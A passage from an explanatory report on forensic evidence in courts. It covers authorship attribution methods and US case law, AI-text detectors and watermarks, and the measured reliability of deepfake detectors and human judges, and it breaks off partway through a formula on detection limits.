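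Morrison and Thompson argue that validation must cover whatever produced the conclusion, including the expert. They do not insist that experts stop listening to recordings, but if an opinion combines listening, a program's output and the expert's private way of weighing the two, testing the program alone does not show how often the opinion is wrong. They would treat testing of the whole process, under conditions like those of the case, as both necessary and sufficient for admission under *Daubert*, and peer review, standards and general acceptance as mere proxies.

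This is sound in principle but difficult in practice because listeners tire. Basu and colleagues first planned 122 pairs per listener and had to halve the number, while the software compared thousands. Even if an expert correctly judges all 30 different-speaker pairs in a blind test, the result is statistically compatible with a true false positive rate of nearly 10%. On that evidence alone, a court could not safely give the expert's "same speaker" conclusion a likelihood ratio much above 10.

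## Can software show who, or what, wrote a text, and have courts accepted it?

Software can often identify who wrote a disputed text if it has thousands of words from each of a few candidates. The texts in the leading court cases are mostly threats and emails about a page long, and the expert has more often been a linguist reading closely than an engineer running a program. American judges have usually let these experts point out similarities between two texts, but have often stopped them from saying that one person wrote both. Judges have encountered AI-text detectors mainly in cases about students accused of cheating.

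### What a linguist looks for

Linguists call one person's way of using language an idiolect. *Who Wrote This?* (Ainsworth and Juola, 2019) describes an Illinois kidnapping in which the ransom note said to leave the money in a trash can "on the devil strip". Few English speakers know the phrase, but the linguist Roger Shuy recognized it as a term used around Akron, Ohio, for the grass between sidewalk and curb. Only one suspect came from Akron, and he was the kidnapper.

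Experts in this tradition, known as forensic stylistics, list writing habits called style markers. These include misspellings, punctuation, contractions, and choices such as "I know you hate me" over "I know that you hate me". In one police investigation, Robert Leonard compared an anonymous letter with one by a known writer. Both letters sometimes shortened "cannot" to "can't" but never shortened "I am" to "I'm". Both also repeated a verb from one sentence to the next for ironic effect, a device so unusual that experts in rhetoric had no ready name for it. The suspect confessed when police presented the analysis.

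The method's weakness is that a good reader can often build a case for either side. Selznick's *Forensic Linguistics* (2024), a law review article on both traditions, illustrates this with a ransom note from the 1932 Lindbergh baby kidnapping. The note has "Mony" with a capital, as German nouns have, "anyding" for "anything", "gut" for "good", and the dollar sign after the figure. These features suggest a German speaker, and Bruno Hauptmann, the man executed for the murder, was a German immigrant. But the writer also spelled "signature" and "indication" correctly while getting "where" and "ready" wrong, and used English word order in one long sentence. That suggests someone pretending to be a poorly educated German. Selznick thinks two honest experts with only this note could have reached opposite conclusions. The police had thirteen notes, which would have allowed a firmer analysis.

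Knowing about a case can bias an expert's analysis. In August 2004, London's antiterrorism police phoned Tim Grant, a newly qualified forensic linguist. They said they had arrested a "high-value terrorist" and would have to release him in forty hours unless they could prove he had written a thirty-page document. Grant writes in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022) that he was thrilled, gathered a team and went to Scotland Yard in a police car with its siren on. He now believes he compromised the integrity of the analysis before it began.

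### What a program counts

The other tradition, often called stylometry, counts features that no one can dispute. The simplest is average word length, which the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus de Morgan proposed as a test of authorship. A program measures the disputed text and each candidate's known writing, then chooses the candidate whose writing is closest. Ainsworth and Juola call this method only "somewhat accurate", because most people have a similar average word length, and because the same person uses longer words in a scientific article than in a letter to a cousin.

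Very common words work better for identifying a writer, since a writer needs "but" and "of" whatever the topic. José Binongo used the fifty most common words to study *The Royal Book of Oz*, published under L. Frank Baum's name after he died. Baum used "but", "so" and "which" much more often than his successor, Ruth Plumly Thompson, who preferred words like "up", "back" and "down". The book's word use matched Thompson's. Programs also count short letter sequences, such as "ing", which reflect word endings and spelling habits as well as vocabulary.

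This example uses made-up figures to show how such a comparison might go for the letter about the hospital manager. The letter is 1,000 words long. The linguist has emails from the nurse and from one colleague, and writing by fifty other people on the ward as a reference. The table gives uses per 1,000 words. The "usual spread" is the standard deviation, which measures how much people on the ward differ from one another.

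| | Ward average | Usual spread | Letter | Nurse | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "but" | 5 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| "which" | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| "of" | 28 | 5 | 23 | 25.5 | 33 |
| letters "ing" | 30 | 6 | 33 | 33 | 24 |

The program divides each difference by the usual spread, so that frequent words do not outweigh rare ones. For "but", the nurse's writing differs from the letter by 1 use, or half the spread, and the colleague's differs by 5 uses, or two and a half times the spread. Averaged over the four rows, the nurse's distance from the letter is 0.5 and the colleague's is 2.25. John Burrows, a literary scholar, published a well-known measure of this kind in 2002. Real programs apply it to a hundred or more words.

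The nurse is clearly the nearer of the two, but a program that picks the nearest candidate will always pick somebody, even if the real author is a hospital porter whose emails nobody collected. To say how strong the evidence is, the linguist needs to know how often a distance of about 0.5 occurs. Suppose it occurs in 40% of pairs of texts by the same person on the ward and in 4% of pairs by different people. The likelihood ratio is then 10. If twenty people could equally well have written the letter, and the linguist has tested only the nurse, the odds that the nurse wrote it start at 1 to 19 and become 10 to 19, which is a probability of about 34%. Authorship experts have rarely reported likelihood ratios, even when they have counted features and analyzed them statistically.

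### How error depends on length, candidates and genre

The highest accuracy Selznick cites comes from a comparison of thirty-nine computational tests. A weighted combination of them identified the correct one of two authors up to 97% of the time when the samples were long enough. A court should not assume the same accuracy for a short note whose author may not be among the suspects.

Word rates are less reliable in short texts. If the letter about the manager had only 200 words, one extra "which" would raise that word's rate by 5 per 1,000, more than three times the usual spread. Maciej Eder tested the effect of length on English novels and reported in 2015 that results became unreliable below about 5,000 words, though he later found that some writers were recognizable from much less. The nurse's letter is too short by either standard.

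More candidates also mean more chances of a coincidental resemblance. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested a program that tried to match anonymous blog posts to one of 100,000 writers. It named the right writer in over 20% of cases. That is remarkable with so many candidates, and useful to an investigator, but a witness who was wrong nearly 80% of the time would be of little use to a jury. When the researchers let the program decline to answer, more than 80% of its answers were right, but it identified only about half as many authors.

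Most legal disputes involve a short list of possible authors, such as the people with access to a computer, which makes the method more useful. Selznick compares this to blood types. AB-negative blood at a crime scene cannot single out one person from everyone in the world, but it is strong evidence if only one of three suspects has it. This reasoning depends on the police having drawn up the right list.

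A change of genre is harder to handle, because people write differently to a boss, a friend and an enemy. If the only known writing is two years of work emails, some of the differences between them and an angry anonymous letter will come from the situation, not the writer. Similarities can also mislead, because two emails about the same budget will share vocabulary whoever wrote them.

Juola argues in slides published by NIST that authorship analysis already has most of what a court could want, including predefined algorithms and large samples by known authors. Ainsworth and Juola add that many of these methods meet the standard in a 2016 report by the US president's science advisers, who called for studies showing that a forensic method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate. They have a good case for the methods in general, but a method's accuracy on novels is weak evidence of its accuracy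 on a threat written on a postcard. Grant wants researchers to validate the whole procedure an expert follows to answer a question in a case, rather than a program or a general approach.

The law professor Lawrence Solan invented two witnesses to compare a tested program with an untested expert. "Lucy" uses an algorithm that has been right in 88% of tests. "Lacy" relies on 36 style markers and long experience, and has never tested herself. Lacy may be more accurate, especially if she accepts only easy cases, but neither she nor the jury can know. Ainsworth and Juola, who retell this, conclude that the problem is not knowing how accurate she is.

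A language model can now take Lacy's role. *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) tested whether models could tell if one person had written both texts in a pair. The models could do this without special training and could explain their answers in terms of style. These explanations may sound persuasive but need not reflect how the model reached its answer. Any blind test of such a model would have to use writing that was not in its training data.

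### From Clifford to Zajac

The American rulings begin with the case of Russell Clifford, a former police chief of Saltsburg, Pennsylvania, whom prosecutors accused of mailing threatening letters to his successor. Both the threats and correspondence signed with Clifford's name misspelled "figure" as "figuar" and "explosives" as "explodsives". The FBI reported a "strong likelihood" that he had written the threats, but said that such results were for investigators and "not intended for testimony".

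In *United States v. Clifford* (1982), a federal judge in the Western District of Pennsylvania barred the prosecution from comparing misspellings in threatening letters with those in Clifford's writing, with or without an expert. The prosecution had planned to let the jury make the comparison without an expert, but the judge held a hearing on the method. Murray Miron, a professor who worked with the FBI, testified that he judged how rare a word was from a count of a million words of published American English. The judge pointed out that the threats spelled a street name "Chestnut" while Clifford's samples had "Chesnu". Miron gave this difference little weight because the count was no guide to street names. The judge took this as confirmation that the result depended on how much weight the expert chose to give each feature. He also noted that someone might have copied a letter, taken it down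 from dictation or disguised its style to implicate somebody else.

In *United States v. Clifford* (1983), the Third Circuit reversed the trial judge. It held that evidence need not prove authorship beyond reasonable doubt to be admissible, and that jurors could examine two unusual misspellings themselves and weigh them with the other evidence. The ruling allows jurors to compare texts without a linguist, although lawyers sometimes cite it as a ruling against linguists.

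An expert did testify in the next important case, in which Roy Van Wyk was accused of sending threatening letters to women. The government offered James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent who had worked on the Unabomber investigation. Fitzgerald had read 22 letters to get a feel for them, marked their features in four colors, and concluded that Van Wyk had written all the disputed ones. He had no degree in linguistics, but the judge accepted that his experience qualified him.

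The District of New Jersey's *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000) split his evidence into three parts:

- He could describe similarities and idiosyncrasies in the letters, and say how often he had seen a given habit in his work.
- He could not name the author. The method had no known error rate, no meaningful peer review and no rule for how much writing an analyst needs, and the judge feared that jurors would give an FBI agent's conclusion more weight than it deserved.
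- He could not draw on Van Wyk's history with the women. In effect, the judge wrote, the agent was saying that Van Wyk was the author because he was the aggressor, when the trial was supposed to decide whether he was the aggressor because he was the author.

The judge borrowed the compromise from cases on handwriting, where courts had allowed experts to point out similarities but not to name the writer.

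Fitzgerald had earned a master's degree in linguistics by the time he appeared in the prosecution of Thomas Zajac over a pipe bomb in Salt Lake City. Three letters concerned that bombing and two earlier bombings in Illinois. Fitzgerald said "with a likelihood bordering on certainty" that one person had written all three letters, but he did not say that person was Zajac. When he did the analysis, he knew that police had matched a fingerprint from the bomb materials to Zajac.

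Fitzgerald's reasons included sentences that began with "And", similar phrases, and an asterisk used to mark a footnote in two of the letters. He said such asterisks were very rare in an FBI database he had designed, which held more than 2,500 threatening communications. The defense called William Eggington, a linguistics professor, who said three one-page letters were too few and that research supported a minimum of five documents. He added that Fitzgerald had ignored differences between the letters. One said "we" where the others said "I", and only one used "would".

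In *United States v. Zajac* (District of Utah, 2010), the judge barred testimony about the letter from Downers Grove, Illinois, because it had too few similarities to the other two letters to support the expert's conclusion. He also barred the expert, Fitzgerald, from testifying that the writer was a native English speaker in his mid-thirties or older. He let Fitzgerald tell the jury about seven phrases that the other two letters shared, but not that one person wrote both. The judge did not accept that an expert needs five documents just to describe similarities.

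The judge was also unimpressed by the database, because he knew little about how its letters had been chosen and because it could not show what ordinary writers do. Yet he let Fitzgerald say, from experience, that starting a sentence with "And" is uncommon. Opposing lawyers can examine a database, but they can't examine thirty years of reading. It is also not obvious that starting a sentence with "And" is rare.

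### What later courts did with the compromise

The compromise has not become a rule. Dundon, in *‘A Shifting Precipice of Unsettled Law’?* (2023), set out to trace the whole line of American cases on forensic stylistics, which nobody had done before. Selznick covers much of the same ground, and the results vary:

| Case | What the court allowed |
|---|---|
| *New Jersey v. McGuire* (2011), murder | Linguists for each side compared the texts |
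| *Fahlman v. Lagomarsino* (2012), will contest in California | Opinion that the dead person had not written a key letter |
| *People v. Coleman* (2014), Illinois | Similarities only, with a defense linguist pointing out differences |
| *Dutcher v. Bold Films* (2019), federal court in Utah | Linguist's testimony, without restriction |
| *In re Masters* (2019), California prisoner's challenge to his conviction | Opinion that he probably had not written incriminating documents |
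| *Kleiman v. Wright* (2020), federal court in Florida | Opinion that disputed and known documents probably shared an author |

The meaning of these cases is disputed. Dundon reads *Kleiman* as limiting the linguist to similarities and differences, but Selznick says this is wrong. Reported decisions are also a small sample, because there is no ruling when nobody challenges an expert. The linguist Carole Chaski, who counts sentence structures and the punctuation around them, has described three hearings after which judges let her testify. None of those cases is in the table.

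In two of the California cases, courts let experts say that someone had *not* written a text. Treating exclusion more leniently makes some sense, because a text that breaks a habit the writer otherwise always keeps can be strong evidence against authorship, while many people may share the habits that point toward it. But people do break habits when they are angry, drunk or disguising their writing, so an expert who rules a writer out also needs an error rate.

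Selznick proposes applying the *Daubert* factors to computational experts and the looser approach of *Kumho Tire*, which allows expertise based on experience, to stylistic experts. Courts now mix the two approaches with no clear pattern. The proposal would, awkwardly, require error rates from computational experts but let stylistic experts rely on training and experience. *Authorship Attribution under the Rules of Evidence* argues that many methods used by law enforcement have not been soundly tested and that the rules leave laypeople to judge them.

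The compromise has a similar weakness. It keeps the expert from naming the author, but jurors still use the list of similarities to decide who wrote the text, and the list is of little use unless they know how many other people share those habits. In *Van Wyk*, their only guide to this was the agent's memory of what he had seen. A validated likelihood ratio would give jurors more information than a list and still leave the question of authorship to them.

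### An English email

In *On Admissible Linguistic Evidence*, Coulthard (2013) describes his testimony in an English trial, with the names changed. Someone had sent an email from the account of a software salesman, "Goggin", assuring a contact that rumors about the company's accounts were false. Four people could have been involved: Goggin, the chief executive "Widdowson", the finance director, and an assistant who could send emails in Goggin's name. Coulthard could search about 190,000 emails and other texts.

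The lawyers wanted him to say how likely it was that a given person had written the email. He refused because that would amount to an opinion on guilt, which only someone who has heard all the evidence can give. Instead, he checked whether the language choices in the email were compatible with each person's known writing. If they were, he rated how distinctive those choices were on a five-point scale.

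The email misspelled "rumours" as "rhumours" three times and had several typing slips, while Goggin's emails from that time had none. It ended "Best Regards", which Goggin never used with that contact. Words such as "peddled", "disgruntled" and "fully expensed" appeared in Widdowson's emails but not in Goggin's. The assistant's minutes were full of similar typing errors. Coulthard concluded that the wording was compatible with Widdowson's and the typing with the assistant's, and that both were distinctive. This fits an email that one person dictated to another.

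English judges therefore heard more than the "similarities only" evidence of *Van Wyk*, but no expert named an author or gave a probability. Experts at an American workshop thought most of the testimony would also have been admissible in the United States. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and Coulthard expected to testify again at a retrial.

He was uneasy about his report because it did not say how common the words were. He had searched Google for longer and longer phrases from the email until it found no matches, but almost any long phrase is unique, so this does not show who wrote the email. For the published paper he compared seven months of emails by the two men, adjusting for Goggin having written over 2.5 times as many. Of the 22 words and phrases that clearly favored one man, 19 favored Widdowson.

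This is better evidence, but it's weaker than 19 to 3 sounds. Eight of the 19 appeared in only one of Widdowson's 1,234 emails. Widdowson had been writing about the same rumors, as an accountant would, so some of his vocabulary came from the topic. Goggin's own notes of a phone briefing earlier that day contained "under attack" and "disgruntled employee", so he could have repeated phrases he had just heard. The misspellings and the sign-off are harder to explain that way, and they may be the strongest part of the analysis.

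### Did a machine write it?

In 1982, the judge in *Clifford* worried that the person who wrote out a letter might not have composed it. Chatbots have made this problem common. If the nurse asked one to draft the letter about the manager, it may not show her usual use of words like "but" and "which". She would still be responsible for sending it, so a detector that flagged the letter as AI-written would not clear her.

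AI-text detectors work in two main ways. Some measure predictability. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The detector averages these into a number called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability of each word

If the model typically gave each word a 1-in-10 chance, the perplexity is 10, and less predictable text scores higher. Language models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. But contracts, lab reports and plain, careful prose are predictable too, whoever wrote them. Other detectors are neural networks trained on many human and machine texts to tell the two apart, much as a deepfake detector is trained on images.

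Early detectors of AI-written text performed poorly. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written texts in the company's own test and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 3. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. The best products have since improved a great deal. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on material such as news articles, reviews and résumés. Only the commercial product Pangram could hold its false positive rate to 0.5% without missing much of the AI text.

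If a detector flags 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 180. That is strong evidence if those rates hold for the disputed text, but they may not hold for a very short text, a new language model, or an essay that a student wrote and a chatbot corrected. In that last case, it is unclear whether the essay should count as AI-written.

Low false positive rates also add up. Suppose a student writes forty essays for a degree, all honestly, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays. If the errors fell at random, the chance of at least one false accusation would be about 33%. They probably do not fall at random. A student whose natural style is predictable may get flagged again and again, while most students never do, and a second flag then adds little to the first. (Non-native writers may be at particular risk, which a later section takes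 up.)

### Watermarks

The company that runs a language model can watermark its text by slightly changing the model's word choices, in a pattern that readers don't notice but that someone with the key can test for. This test doesn't rely on how machines happen to write. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential version.

Each time the model is about to choose a word, a secret key and the preceding word sort the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. The model leans toward green words. Someone who writes without the key will land on green about half the time, if the lists are the same size, while the watermarked model will do so more often. The test counts the green words and asks how surprising the count is:

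z = (green words − T/2) ÷ √(T/4), where T is the number of words

In a 200-word text, chance would give about 100 green words. If the text has 140, z is about 5.7, and chance alone would produce a count that high about once in 130 million texts. In a 20-word text with the same proportion, 14 green words, chance would produce a count that high about once in 17 texts, so a watermark is very weak evidence in something as short as a text message.

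This is a big advantage over an ordinary detector, because the false positive rate is calculated from the key and does not depend on whether the writer's style resembles a machine's. The calculation still relies on assumptions. Text that repeats itself or quotes a watermarked passage can raise the count, and an examiner who tries many keys is more likely to get a false alarm.

Google DeepMind described a related system, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024 and tried it on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot. A party who wants to use such a watermark in court will generally need help from the company, which holds the key. In the US, Rule 901(b)(9), the little-used provision on systems shown to produce accurate results, seems to fit this kind of evidence. The opposing side would want to check that the key had stayed secret and run the test on its own texts.

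A clear watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's model produced at least part of the wording, but it does not show who typed the request, whether the content is true, or whether the student had permission to use the tool. The absence of a watermark proves almost nothing, because the text may have come from a model that doesn't add one, or a person may have edited the watermark out.

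### Detector scores in school and university discipline

A school or university can usually punish a student without meeting the rules for expert evidence, so a detector score may carry more weight there than it could in a trial. Courts then review whether the institution acted fairly, and the outcome has depended on what other evidence the institution had.

In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), the parents of a Massachusetts high school student asked a federal court to block his punishment for using AI in a history project. Turnitin, a plagiarism checker used by schools, had flagged the work. But the teacher had also checked the revision history, which showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that did not exist. The court denied the parents' request.

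In 2026, a New York state judge ruled against Adelphi University, which had disciplined a student over an essay that Turnitin's detector flagged as AI-written. New York courts reviewing a private university's discipline ask whether it followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its decision. The ruling is therefore about how the university treated the student, and it does not decide whether a detector's score would be admissible in a trial.

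Neither court examined the detector under *Daubert* or *Frye*, the standards judges use to assess an expert's method. At a trial, the side relying on the score would have to say which version of the product produced it, how often that version wrongly flags writing of the same kind and length, and who had tested it. The product's maker may be the only party that has this information.

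## How reliable are deepfake detectors outside the laboratory?

Many detectors that score almost perfectly on older research tests do little better than chance on fakes shared online, or on fakes from generators newer than the detector's training data. Some commercial products do much better. How reliable a detector would be on the tenant's video depends on the product and its version, how a forger would have made the video, and what has happened to the file since.

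### What detectors look for

Many image generators build a picture by enlarging a coarse version of it, which can leave faint, regular patterns in the pixels. Speech generators finish by turning codes or a rough spectrum into a sound wave, which can also leave traces. Other signs can include a face that flickers from one frame to the next, lips that close at the wrong moment for a "b", or a voice with an echo that doesn't suit the room.

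A learned detector isn't programmed to look for these signs, and in training it will use anything that separates the files labeled genuine from those labeled fake. If the developers saved the fakes at lower quality than the genuine files, it may learn to detect low quality. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) tests for such shortcuts by adding a very simple classifier to a general-purpose model that wasn't trained to spot fakes. Any part of a benchmark that this combination solves doesn't require forensic skill.

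Examiners can also look for physical errors themselves. *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back* (Kupferschmidt, 2026) describes how Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, checks shadows and reflections. In a photo lit by one lamp, a line from any point on a shadow through the point on the object that casts it leads back to the lamp. Several such lines should meet at one place, and if one person's shadow points somewhere else, someone has probably altered the picture. This check needs no training examples, and an examiner can draw the lines for a jury. But the photo must have clear shadows, and a fake with correct shadows will pass.

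Examiners can separately check a file's structure and metadata, and this evidence doesn't depend on how realistic a fake looks. A phone's video file consists of blocks that hold the footage, an index, the recording time and often the device model. Manufacturers arrange these blocks differently, and editing programs usually rearrange them when they save a file. An examiner may therefore be able to say that the tenant's file has the structure her phone produces, or that an editing program saved it last. However, messaging apps also rewrite files and strip their metadata, and people can change metadata. Even an intact file can't show that the scene wasn't staged.

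### Fakes from real circulation

In 2024 a nonprofit called TrueMedia.org ran a free website where journalists, fact-checkers and later the public could submit suspicious files. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) turned these submissions and some flagged social media posts into a test set of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites. Seven people labeled the files by looking for original sources, fact-checks and visible signs of AI, and dropped any file they could not classify.

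The researchers measured detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They tested three open detectors for each type of file, then retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest.

| | Open detectors, older tests | Same detectors, 2024 files | After retraining | Best commercial product |
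|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.56–0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | little change for most | 0.90 |

NIST's *GenAI* program, which is building harder tests, cites a similar fall of 45% to 50% in performance between academic tests and operational use. A detector whose AUC drops from 0.96 to 0.50 has fallen by 48% and can no longer tell fakes from genuine files. A juror could instead take the percentage to mean that the tools are wrong about half the time, or half as good as before.

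A court can use a detector's error rates, but not its AUC, to judge how strongly a flag indicates a fake. The best open video detector flagged 50% of the fakes and 31% of the genuine videos, so its flag had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Retraining raised this to about 3.8, still far below the 18 of the imaginary detector in the landlord's case. One audio detector flagged every clip, so its flags were no evidence that a clip was fake.

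Commercial products did better, although none of the 22 reached 90% accuracy. The best video product was right 78% of the time and the third-best 59%. The researchers name the seven suppliers, including Hive, Pindrop and Reality Defender, but their contracts barred them from saying which results belonged to which product. A court therefore can't tell from this study whether the product used in its case ranked near the top or the bottom.

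Some of these figures overstate the detectors' accuracy. When the labelers could not trace an audio file, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors had flagged it and it also sounded or seemed wrong in some other way. This favors commercial audio detectors, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge. The retrained detectors also had an advantage, because their test files came from the same year and the same websites as their new training files. But people submitted many of these files because they were hard to judge, so the average clip online may be easier, though a recording disputed in court is probably not an average clip.

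Video detectors were also about 31% less accurate when a video mixed real and altered faces, and about 17% less accurate when the forger had changed something other than a face. Most of these detectors are designed on the assumption that a fake is fake throughout and that the face has been altered. They could easily miss an edit to only the moment when the landlord's foot meets the door.

### Generators the detector has never seen

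Newer systems can generate a whole scene from a written description or a single photo. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent detectors on 2,691 clips. These were 271 genuine five-second clips, each showing one person speaking, and matching fakes made by seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026.

The best detector had an AUC of 0.70 and an equal error rate of 36%. Another, which had an AUC of 0.94 on a 2025 test made up mostly of face manipulations, scored 0.50 here. Against one commercial generator, a detector's AUC was 0.14, much worse than guessing. It gave most of the fakes lower scores than the genuine clips, so the features it had learned to treat as signs of forgery were more common in the real video than in the fakes.

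The detectors date from 2025 and 2026, but all were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated face videos, so a detector's publication date is a poor guide to which fakes it can recognize.

Retraining did not reliably improve detection of fakes from unfamiliar generators. When the researchers retrained the best detector on fakes from one open-source generator, its AUC rose to 0.93 or more on three commercial generators absent from its training data, but stayed at about 0.70 on a fourth. Training on a different open-source generator left its average AUC almost unchanged, and training on another lowered it.

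Speech detectors have the same problem. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight existing models, without retraining them, on English and Spanish speech generated by ten systems, most of them from 2025. The best model had an equal error rate of 29%, and four had rates of 47% or higher. On fakes from one voice conversion program, which turns one person's speech into another's voice, every detector had an equal error rate of at least 41%. The clips lasted at most four seconds, which probably made them harder to classify than a longer call.

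### Compression and resharing

A picture posted to social media loses detail to compression and probably loses its metadata, and each further email or repost may change it again. Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo who also teaches law, makes this point in The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (2026). By the time somebody sues, perhaps three years later, the original is probably gone.

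Compression discards information, so if it is applied in the same way to genuine and fake files, it can't improve the best possible test and will often make it worse. Sharma and Wang found that MP3 compression raised their best detector's equal error rate from 27% to 48%. They think it removed fine high-frequency detail that the detector relied on.

Adding noise instead lowered that detector's equal error rate to 17%. Sharma and Wang processed only the fake clips, so the noise itself may have helped the detector distinguish them from the clean genuine speech. For the same reason, the test can't show how often the detector would flag a genuine recording that had been through a messaging app, which is the figure the tenant would need.

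*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) shows how detectors can come to classify genuine speech as fake. A neural codec is a network that compresses speech into a short string of codes and then rebuilds the sound. Many new speech generators use the rebuilding half as their last step. Most of these generators are proprietary, so to prepare detectors for new fakes, developers often substitute real speech that has been through a codec and label it fake. A detector trained this way may learn to treat codec traces as signs of forgery. It is then more likely to classify a genuine recording as fake if someone has compressed it with a neural codec.

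### Scores that are not probabilities

Detectors usually output a number between 0 and 1, but without calibration a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the file is fake.

Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, show how much a vendor's threshold matters. They chose 100 difficult images, 79 fake and 21 genuine, and ran 36 systems on them. These were five commercial products, seven general-purpose AI models and 24 open detectors. Any score above 0.5 counted as "fake". Unlike Deepfake-Eval-2024, this test gives each commercial product's results under its own name:

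| Product | AUC | Fakes flagged | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.98 | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 0.92 | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 0.90 | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 0.89 | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 0.70 | 20 of 79 | 0 of 21 |

Although TruthScan and Reality Defender ranked the images about equally well, Reality Defender caught more than twice as many fakes. TruthScan gave most fakes higher scores than the genuine images, but many of those scores were below 0.5, so it missed those fakes. Genuine images were only about 1.5 times as likely as fakes to go unflagged by TruthScan, so the absence of a flag was weak evidence that an image was genuine. A court told that "the software found no sign of manipulation" would probably give this far too much weight.

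The false positive rates are very uncertain because the set has only 21 genuine images. Neural Defend wrongly flagged 3 of them as fake, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 36%. A product that flagged none could still have a true rate of up to about 13%. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the set as a stress test that is too small to establish accuracy in the field.

The test also shows why a court should not rely on accuracy alone. A program that answered "fake" every time would have classified 79% of these images correctly. One open detector had the third-highest accuracy of the 36 systems, at 81%, but wrongly flagged 19 of the 21 genuine images. A lawyer who asked a chatbot would also get results that depended heavily on which one they chose. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 28 of the fakes and none of the genuine images, while GLM-5.2 flagged every genuine image.

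### Can people tell?

American evidence rules leave authenticity to judges, jurors and cross-examining lawyers. According to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), this rests on the unstated premise that these people can tell genuine media from synthetic well enough for the process to work, or can at least recognize when they can't.

The evidence that people can reliably recognize deepfakes is poor. Shykula and colleagues asked an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students from technical universities, to label silent five-second clips that they could replay up to ten times. The students recognized 53% of the new fakes and wrongly called 24% of the genuine clips fake, so a verdict of "fake" had a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. The same students caught about 75% of the fakes in the 2025 test of face manipulations, so the new generators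 probably account for most of the difference. An earlier review of 56 studies, which Shykula and colleagues cite, also found that people performed close to chance.

Jurors would have some advantages over these students. They would hear the sound, watch longer recordings and know about the rest of the case. But knowing about the case can also mislead them, because a juror who already thinks the landlord is violent may find the video more convincing.

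People and software make different mistakes. The students caught 25% of the fakes from one generator and called about the same share of genuine clips fake, so they apparently couldn't tell the two apart. Three of the detectors had AUCs of about 0.8 on the same clips. With another generator, the students caught 77% of the fakes, while most detectors did worse than guessing. An examiner who uses both human judgment and software may catch more fakes than either would alone, but the combination needs to be tested.

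Specialists are not confident either. Grossman and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, write in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (2025) that realistic fakes have become nearly impossible to tell from authentic content, even for computer scientists. In June 2026 the *New York Times* profiled Farid, and PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* relays that deepfakes have left him doubting his own abilities. His loss of confidence is not a measured error rate, but he has more experience than almost anyone who would testify about a disputed video. An expert who claims to spot fakes by eye should have to explain why they don't share his doubts.

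### A tool for courts

Grossman and Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto direct a two-year Canadian project to build a free, open-source detector for judges, clerks and people without lawyers. At the project's launch, Grossman said commercial tools were opaque and often produced false positives, according to paNOW's *Real or fake?* (2025). Grossman told Canadian Lawyer's *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework* that the new tool might not stop sophisticated criminals but could help a family-court judge decide whether "a simple recording" was fabricated or altered.

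The team built a system of several algorithms that vote on whether AI generated a file. By October 2026 Grossman had tried it in two real-life situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful. Grossman told The Canadian Press that the task was "almost daunting" and that the team no longer thinks one tool will be enough. The team now expects to need regulation and public education too.

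Two trials are too few to give a useful estimate of the error rate, and a tool that reports disagreement among its algorithms is safer than one that only reports their average. The result is still discouraging, because the tool was meant for these situations. Agreement would also have needed careful interpretation. If the algorithms were trained on similar collections of old fakes, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so five results of "genuine" would not be five independent pieces of evidence.

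On October 15, 2026, OpenAI told the US judiciary, which was considering changes to its evidence rules, that a scientific method for reliably detecting deepfakes may not be found even as technology advances, according to the Taiwan edition of the *Epoch Times* in *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026). Meta also warned that deepfakes could become a serious problem for courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Both companies make AI generators, so they know the technology well, but they also have a stake in whom the law holds responsible for fakes.

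There is a mathematical reason to take the warning seriously. Suppose a test set is half genuine and half fake. The best possible detector is then right this often:

highest possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × D

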